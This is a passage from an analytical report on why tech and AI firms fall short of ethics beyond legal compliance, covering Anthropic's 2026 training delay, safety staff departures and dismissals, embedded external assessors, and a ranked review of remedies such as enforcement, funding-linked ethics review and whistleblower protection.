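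No law required the delay. SB 53 and the EU code cover having a framework and acting on it, and neither regulates when a developer may start a training run. The closest legal duty is in the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and secure the models adequately. Better protection for the weights would help Anthropic meet that duty, but a company could also do the security work during training.

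Amodei also wants new legislation to let governments block both the release and the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that American regulators do not already have this power. Either his position or the technology has changed a lot since his 2024 warning to California. The prospect of new law may still have influenced the timing. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

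### How much the delay achieves

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That figure measures what Anthropic loses. The benefit to everyone else depends on how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and estimates of that delay are much smaller.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put the figure at a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. On these figures, Anthropic gains one day for every two or three weeks it waits. The company continues the rest of its research during the delay, so it can use any new findings when training starts in January.

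The 14-day wait attracted less attention but may matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from one group's model, which the group calls highly uncertain. The group also has a position to defend, since it wants an early halt to AI research and development and an international agreement to slow down.

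Gaining calendar time was also not Anthropic's stated aim. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. Outsiders can judge this only if the company reports what it changed. Amodei has said that the delay will last longer if the work isn't good enough by January, which gives outsiders something to check.

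Even with the six-week delay, Anthropic could also still be moving much faster than it did the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a recent finding by METR, a non-profit evaluator that had reviewed the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

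The same case shows why motives are hard to judge. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading proves little.

Amodei would probably not be embarrassed by this, because on his theory good conduct is supposed to benefit the company. His essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company gains staff and customers by behaving responsibly and so pushes its rivals to do the same. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. The theory also implies that companies will behave least responsibly where recruits and customers can't see their conduct or don't care about it. The essay supports the theory with Amodei's experience and gives no figures.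 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains more broadly that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Biddle and colleagues would judge Anthropic by its behaviour rather than its motive. On that basis, what counts is that the company announced a commitment to caution and gave something up to keep it. But motive still matters to whether Anthropic would do the same if caution threatened its survival, because that depends on what the company was trying to achieve.

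### Staff who left

People who resign can describe decisions that companies don't announce. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

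The two men therefore disagree less about the danger than about what a responsible person should do about it. Two months later, Amodei replied that Anthropic had "surely" made many mistakes but that its record supported the overall strategy. He wrote that it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Coxon questions whether anyone should be building such systems at this speed, and a six-week delay doesn't address that question.

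David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on compliance, because he had led the writing of its safety reports, a type of document that SB 53 now requires. He had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The model it had shelved days earlier is some evidence for the second claim. That month it also dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information.

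Robinson was in a good position to know whether the reports matched the work behind them. If they did not, OpenAI would be a case of decoupling. But a broken culture could also mean other things, such as exhausted staff or managers who don't listen, and outsiders can check little in either his phrase or the company's reply. Employees who resign in protest are also the most dissatisfied, and those who speak for a company are among the most loyal.

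### Publicity and missing cases

Suppose a company's safety staff object to ten launches in a year. Managers overrule them eight times and give way twice. The company announces one of those two decisions, and a former employee leaks one of the other eight. A newspaper reader who saw only one of these decisions would conclude that the safety staff had real power or none, depending on which it was. The reader could not tell that the staff had won a fifth of their disputes, or whether a new law had raised or lowered that share.

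The way researchers choose cases can make this problem worse. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* selected its four companies partly because they had documented controversies or internal dissent. This is reasonable for studying how ethics staff lose authority, but it excluded any company where they kept it and nobody complained. The delays of 2026 have the opposite bias, because companies chose to publicise them or confirmed them after a newspaper had reported them.

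Legal duties don't always displace ethical practice. In 2026, after disclosure became law, at least two frontier developers did more than disclose. These cases can't show that the law helped, because both companies also faced political pressure, public alarm and models that had become more dangerous. Testing whether it helped would require a complete list of launches, objections and outcomes from before and after the law. The outside assessors who now work inside both companies might be able to see such a list, if the companies keep one.

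## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

A remedy for compliance-only responsibility has to work in companies that would not voluntarily hold back a product. Some proposals try to widen the questions staff ask, which addresses the claim about framing. Others give ethical work its own time, money and authority, which addresses the claim about displacement. Others let outsiders compare a firm's documents with its products, which addresses the claim about symbols. Very few have been properly tested inside a technology firm.

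### Programmes built on values

The oldest proposal comes from general business ethics. Lynn Sharp Paine (1994), in *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, argued that companies should combine concern for the law with managers' responsibility for ethical behaviour. Under this integrity strategy, a company defines its guiding values and builds them into daily operations. At the company with the chatbot for teenagers, a compliance programme would teach the product manager which consents she needs. An integrity programme would also teach her to ask how the chatbot affects a lonely fourteen-year-old, and her bosses would consider the answer when judging her work.

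Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, asked employees of a large financial services company whether they saw its ethics programme as directed at values, compliance or both, and compared the answers with their attitudes and behaviour. A perceived focus on values was associated with seven outcomes, and a perceived focus on compliance with four of those seven. The focus on values generally made the larger separate contribution. Willingness to report misconduct depended on how the two combined, which suggests that employees did not see them as conflicting.

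Treviño led a related survey at six large American companies. It measured seven outcomes, including unethical conduct, awareness of ethical issues and how comfortable employees felt bringing bad news to managers. Killingsworth (2012) reports in *Modeling the Message* that programmes focused on values did better on all seven than those focused on rules and punishment. But the company's conduct mattered more than the type of programme. Nine cultural factors, including fair treatment of employees, leaders' commitment to ethics and open discussion, each improved every outcome. The belief that the programme existed only to protect top managers from blame did the most harm. Staff could easily come to believe this at a firm that keeps records mainly to defend itself, as Waldman's interviewees described.

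The surveys can't establish cause. The same employees rated the programme and the behaviour around them, so someone who liked her boss may have rated everything highly. Companies with decent managers may also be more likely to adopt values programmes.

Killingsworth, a law-firm partner writing for compliance professionals, also cites some experiments. In one, students who could cheat on a test without being caught claimed seven correct answers on average, but only four if they had first tried to list the Ten Commandments. The average was also four when cheating was impossible. When about two dozen laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 report led by Bruno Verschuere, trying to list the commandments did not reduce cheating.

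In another experiment, business students playing managers read a memo from the chief executive and later filed an insurance claim. Some memos said the company does "what it takes to be competitive", while others said it always does what is right. The competitive memo led to many more inflated claims, but mainly from students who already believed strongly that business is moral. Company messages can therefore affect conduct, at least in a classroom. However, the experiment is better evidence that a bad message does harm than that a good one helps.

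The main objection to integrity programmes is that a firm can announce values without acting on them. It can add "we care about young people" to its training slides and leave the chatbot unchanged, which would be ethics washing aimed at its own staff.

### Checklists and discussion

A checklist is a more modest answer to the framing claim. If the review form for the chatbot had included a line about dependence, someone would have had to fill it in. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that it could turn informal efforts into a regular process and give more support to individual staff who raise concerns, but warned that its success would depend on the company's culture. The study is evidence of what practitioners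 wanted and expected from a checklist, but it doesn't show that using one changes the products.

A checklist can encourage box-ticking, where a team takes a completed form as proof that the system is fair. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, try to avoid this by using a deliberately incomplete checklist to start an argument. In three-hour training sessions, groups of up to seven people pick out the most serious issues in a realistic case and decide which ethical requirements are at stake. They then choose practical measures and, if time remains, discuss where those measures conflict. In one exercise, a panicking chatbot user asks for privacy, and participants have to decide whether the chatbot should alert someone else and, if so, whether it should tell the user.

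The discussion is the useful part, because no form could settle that question. A busy firm is also most likely to drop it, because ninety minutes of discussion takes longer than filling in a form and produces nothing to show a regulator. In early pilots, participants had trouble connecting the issues they had found with the relevant requirements, so even the basic steps take practice.

Regulators are meanwhile adopting documents that researchers designed to help developers think. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and campaigning organisations. The participants examined completed examples such as Google's Model Cards, which describe how a model was trained and how well it performs. They thought the documents valuable but feared that companies would:

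- treat the interests of users as secondary;
- document their most admirable models instead of the riskiest;
- rely on disclosure to bring about change by itself;
- shift the duty of responsible use onto users.

A label warning teenagers that they may become attached to the chatbot would be an example of the last. These are concerns, not measured effects, but the second has some support from the New York auditors whose clients kept their results private.

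### Review that holds back money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has some power because it is tied to research funding. Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in studies, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A computer scientist could therefore build a surveillance tool from public data without anyone reviewing what it might do to society.

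Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the process works:

1. Researchers who apply for a grant add a statement, usually a page or more, on the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. They also say what they will do about them.
2. The funding programme picks the proposals it wants to support on their scientific merits.
3. At least two academics comment on each one. One knows the field and the other comes from a different discipline.
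4. The panel either passes the project or asks the researchers to respond, and repeats this if necessary.
5. The panel makes its recommendation, and the programme releases the money.

In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The team on one large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, to test the tutors with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity.

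A project on detecting stress at work got a weaker result. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but at first offered only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds and a meeting, they promised to explain the design's privacy protections in every paper they published. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but they would not stop an employer from misusing the technology.

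The first year also provides unexpected evidence for the framing claim. Researchers were supposed to write about harm to society, but 14 of the 35 statements for small grants raised matters that an institutional review board already covers, such as participants' consent. Most of the researchers interviewed said they often thought about research ethics, yet only three mentioned an issue outside the board's remit. Decades of compulsory review may have taught them that ethics means protecting participants, or they may have mentioned participants because those were the people they met.

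The panel raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, including most of those it passed without asking for a response. In a survey with answers from 23 projects, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could name a concrete change. One of the four was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. One researcher who reported no change had already collected the data when the panel's comments arrived.

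Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the researchers thought beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. There was also no comparison group. Still, all the respondents were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those who passed at the first attempt would do so only if required, so a voluntary scheme would have missed them.

By November 2024, the process had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation by people who run the process (Stanford HAI, 2024). Reviewers or researchers had identified a risk of bias in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures reflect the risks people identify when required to look for them, so they don't measure how many of the harms would have happened.

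### Box-ticking and the power to refuse

One researcher who went through several rounds with the Stanford panel said the last "was a little bit like busy work". Prior review has had this problem for longer in medicine. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that it has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose a further review of what the researchers went on to do. Stanford's organisers were planning something similar, an annual update on whether a project had changed.

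The organisers found that requiring researchers to list risks was not enough. In early statements, researchers named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers required them to say what they would do about it. The same weakness could appear in any law that requires companies to assess risks but not to reduce them.

The panel supported all 41 projects it reviewed, which may mean that it improved the weak ones or that it was too lenient. The funding programme kept the final decision, and at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. In the survey, researchers tended to agree that the panel should be able to reject a proposal. The engineers interviewed were more hesitant, and one feared that reviewers would start to weigh social benefit against scientific merit. One person said that a panel with the power to refuse should share the blame when an approved project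 does harm.

### Whether firms could copy Stanford

Copying the process would take a large firm little staff time. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that an initial screening could remove about half of proposals from full review. If a company starts 200 projects a year, screens out 100 and has two people spend three hours on each of the rest, the first round takes 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks for one person. Later rounds and changes to the product would take additional time.

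Firms would find the authority of Stanford's review harder to copy. Stanford researchers need the funding, and the programme that controls it does not depend on selling the results. The reviewers are professors from other departments, and their first comments are anonymous to protect relations with colleagues. In a firm, the executives who fund a product usually want its revenue, and the reviewers work for those executives. A rejected academic can also look for another funder, so refusal is less drastic than in a company where one committee can end a project.

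Bernstein and colleagues suggest that firms could attach review to something else that teams need, such as permission to hire. This might work better than a check at launch. A team that has spent a year on a chatbot will resist any finding that threatens the release date, but it has much less to lose before it has recruited its engineers. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues support part of the idea, since ethics staff gained standing when managers made their review a condition of release. But product managers in those companies still made the final decision. A review before hiring also could not cover every later change to the software, so a firm would need to review it again after launch.

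### Support for staff who object

Most tools for ethical design assume that an employee who notices a problem can act on it. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes how Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, learned with her colleagues that a client was involved in harming migrant families. The client wanted help with its software, and Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead.

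Wong argues that people in Francine's position need infrastructure rather than a checklist or a broader idea of ethics. By infrastructure he means the organisational processes, communities, standards and laws that determine whether an objection has any effect. A company could redesign its existing privacy reviews, user research and impact assessments so that staff can take part in decisions and see how managers reached them. This is an answer to the displacement claim because it gives ethical work a place in the company and some authority, instead of leaving it to volunteers.

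The executive argued, with some reason, that if one employee may refuse a client on moral grounds, others may refuse for reasons that Francine would find appalling, and the company could not run that way. But a procedure for objections need not give anyone a veto. It could require a named executive to answer in writing, with reasons, within two weeks, which would at least make it harder to send the problem to a contractor and forget it.

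So many interviewees lacked time and authority that giving them both would probably help. But researchers have not yet compared similar firms where one makes this change and the others don't. If a firm adds ten people to its ethics team, the new staff may spend their time on better documentation.

### Duties to act on what a firm finds

If Local Law 144 included a duty to act, the employer whose tool gives women an impact ratio of 0.67 would have to do more than publish the number. It would have to fix the tool or explain which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. A regulator could test that explanation against the product, so this remedy mainly answers the claim about symbols.

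EU law contains parts of this idea. Under the GDPR, a company that assesses a risky use of personal data must set out measures against the risks and consult the regulator before starting if a high risk would remain. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027, will require providers to adopt measures against the risks they identify.

Such a duty can give firms a reason to find fewer problems, as in the example of the lender, so legislators would also have to require serious testing. Written justifications can also become routine. If regulators accept "the alternative would reduce accuracy" from one company, other companies' lawyers will soon use the same justification.

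### Duties of care

A duty of care would require a firm to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not a specific rule mentions that harm. The lawyers reviewing the chatbot could no longer consider only consent and data storage, because a court might later ask what the company had known about dependence. The law would cover many harms that are now lawful, and would require some practices that now go beyond compliance.

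Companies object that they cannot tell in advance what is reasonable. One company might alert parents to every intimate conversation, while another might copy its competitors and hope that a judge accepts it. The procedures that employers adopted under Title VII's broad ban on discrimination give some reason to fear that companies will copy their competitors.

American privacy law provides contrary evidence. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied did more than the written rules required because the FTC kept expanding what it counted as unfair. The difference may depend on who interprets the broad duty. The duty shrinks if firms interpret it and judges defer to them, but an active regulator can keep it demanding.

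Detailed rules can limit what employers are willing to show. Nearly all the audits published in New York covered only the groups named in the law. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief based on their earlier interviews, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) warn that official toolkits and numerical thresholds for fairness could backfire, because a measure that suits one product may do harm in another. They still want widely accepted standards, because without them ethics staff find it almost impossible to argue that the company should not launch a new AI feature at all.

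Legislators can combine a broad standard with a specific rule. A law might require reasonable care to prevent dependence among young users and also ban notifications from companion chatbots at night. The company would have one clear obligation, but could not claim that meeting it was enough to comply with the law. The ban would also be easier to check than a requirement to hold a meeting about notifications, since any user can see whether they arrive at night.

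### Staff, capacity and enforcement

The law can also require a company to employ people with the means to do ethical work. Under the GDPR, a company that must have a data protection officer must also give that person adequate resources and may not dismiss them for doing the job. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions address displacement more directly than a documentation duty, which may leave staff no time for anything else.

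Influence is hard to legislate because a chief executive can give a privacy office a generous budget and still leave it out of important decisions. Fixed staffing rules would also burden small firms most, and these already face the greatest pressure to survive. Ali and colleagues suggest requiring firms to include ethics work in the early stages of a project. A regulator could check this from the dates on documents, though the dates would not show whether anyone had taken the work into account.

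There is better evidence for stronger enforcement than for any change in the wording of duties. Larger and more likely fines increased compliance in Sooy's experiment, and studies of cookie banners suggest that many firms have more room to improve than his participants did. But only the prospect of having to admit fault publicly encouraged participants to go beyond the minimum.

The day-care studies are a reason for caution about small fines. If a large company can pay a fine out of a morning's revenue, its managers may treat it as little more than the price of the offence.

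### Assessors inside the companies

Outside scrutiny addresses the claim about symbols if the outsider can see more than the company chooses to show. The assessor who judged Google's privacy programme in 2012 relied on Google's own answers. Two frontier AI developers have now given assessors internal access.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who | Six staff of METR, the non-profit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
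| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto for the company, which can require narrow redactions | Independent, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out OpenAI's terms. Anthropic offers one organisation a broad view, while OpenAI offers narrower views to four. OpenAI's arrangement may suit specialists, but it makes it easier for a problem to fall outside all four assignments.

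The right to publish is the important difference from the New York audits, but it is incomplete at both companies. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing decision. A delay matters most just before a launch, when a report could still change what the company does. Assessors could reduce these problems by stating how much the company removed, how long it delayed publication, and whether they agreed with its reasons.

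The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas embedded assessors are there because the company agreed to have them. Assessors who hope to stay may soften their reports without being asked, and over time they may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. These organisations also focus on dangerous capabilities and the behaviour of frontier models, so they could entirely miss a chatbot that makes teenagers dependent.

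Both schemes are too new to have a track record. A published report criticising a launch the company had already decided on would suggest that a scheme was working.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports the company as saying that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

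The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information passed to whom and what the policies allowed. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leaked detail about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a rule against careless disclosure can also be used to punish disclosures the company dislikes, and colleagues who are unsure which has happened may say less, whatever OpenAI's motive was. About a month later, OpenAI announced METR as one of its embedded assessors, which gives future conversations a clearer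 basis but does not settle the dispute about earlier ones.

Legal protection is meant to reduce the fear of retaliation. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so someone who takes a concern to one may have less protection than someone who takes it to the government. A simple amendment could add approved assessors to the list and require them to keep technical secrets.

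Ali and colleagues recommend that governments and companies give stronger protection to people who report misconduct, and surveys give some support. Killingsworth cites a private study of 45 possible predictors of misconduct, in which fear of retaliation and discomfort with speaking up were the strongest. Misconduct could also cause the fear, because people in a corrupt office have more to be afraid of. He also cites Feldman and Lobel's finding that rewards and other incentives increased reporting of violations that people did not find morally offensive, but made little difference when the violation outraged them. Protection may therefore matter most for breaches that are unlikely to cause outrage, such as a skipped safety test.

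Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or, under SB 53, a danger of catastrophe. They do little for an employee who believes that a lawful product is harming its users. Francine's complaint would probably not have been protected unless the client's conduct or her employer's part in it was illegal. Whistleblower protection can expose a firm whose conduct contradicts its documents, but it leaves much of the gap between law and ethics unaddressed.

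### The remedies ranked

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they do what their supporters intend. A low rank often means that nobody has tested the remedy. Enforcement is intended only to bring firms up to the legal minimum, so its rank reflects the evidence for that effect alone.

| Rank | Remedy | What it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stronger enforcement | Failure to reach the legal minimum | Randomised experiments with fines and public fault; growth of privacy work after the FTC began to act |
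| 2 | Review that can hold back money or a launch | Framing and displacement | Changes to AI projects at Stanford; interviews at technology companies |
| 3 | Values programmes | Framing | Employee surveys at several large companies |
| 4 | Whistleblower protection | Symbols | Surveys linking fear of retaliation with misconduct |
| 5 | Checklists with discussion | Framing | Practitioners' views and pilot training |
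| 6 | Duties of care and duties to act | Framing and symbols | Employment and privacy law, which point in different directions |
| 7 | Support for objectors and required capacity | Displacement | Interviews that show a shortage of time and authority |
| 8 | Embedded assessors | Symbols | Announcements from October and November 2026 |

The order of second and third place is debatable. The surveys of values programmes covered more organisations, but Stanford's researchers identified specific changes in individual AI projects, which is closer to what a remedy for technology firms has to achieve.

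A large company could improve the evidence for the second remedy without waiting for a law. It could randomly choose half of its new projects, require an ethics review before those teams can hire, and have outsiders compare the finished products from both groups a year later. If the reviewed teams wrote longer documents but built the same products as the other teams, the review should rank lower among the remedies.
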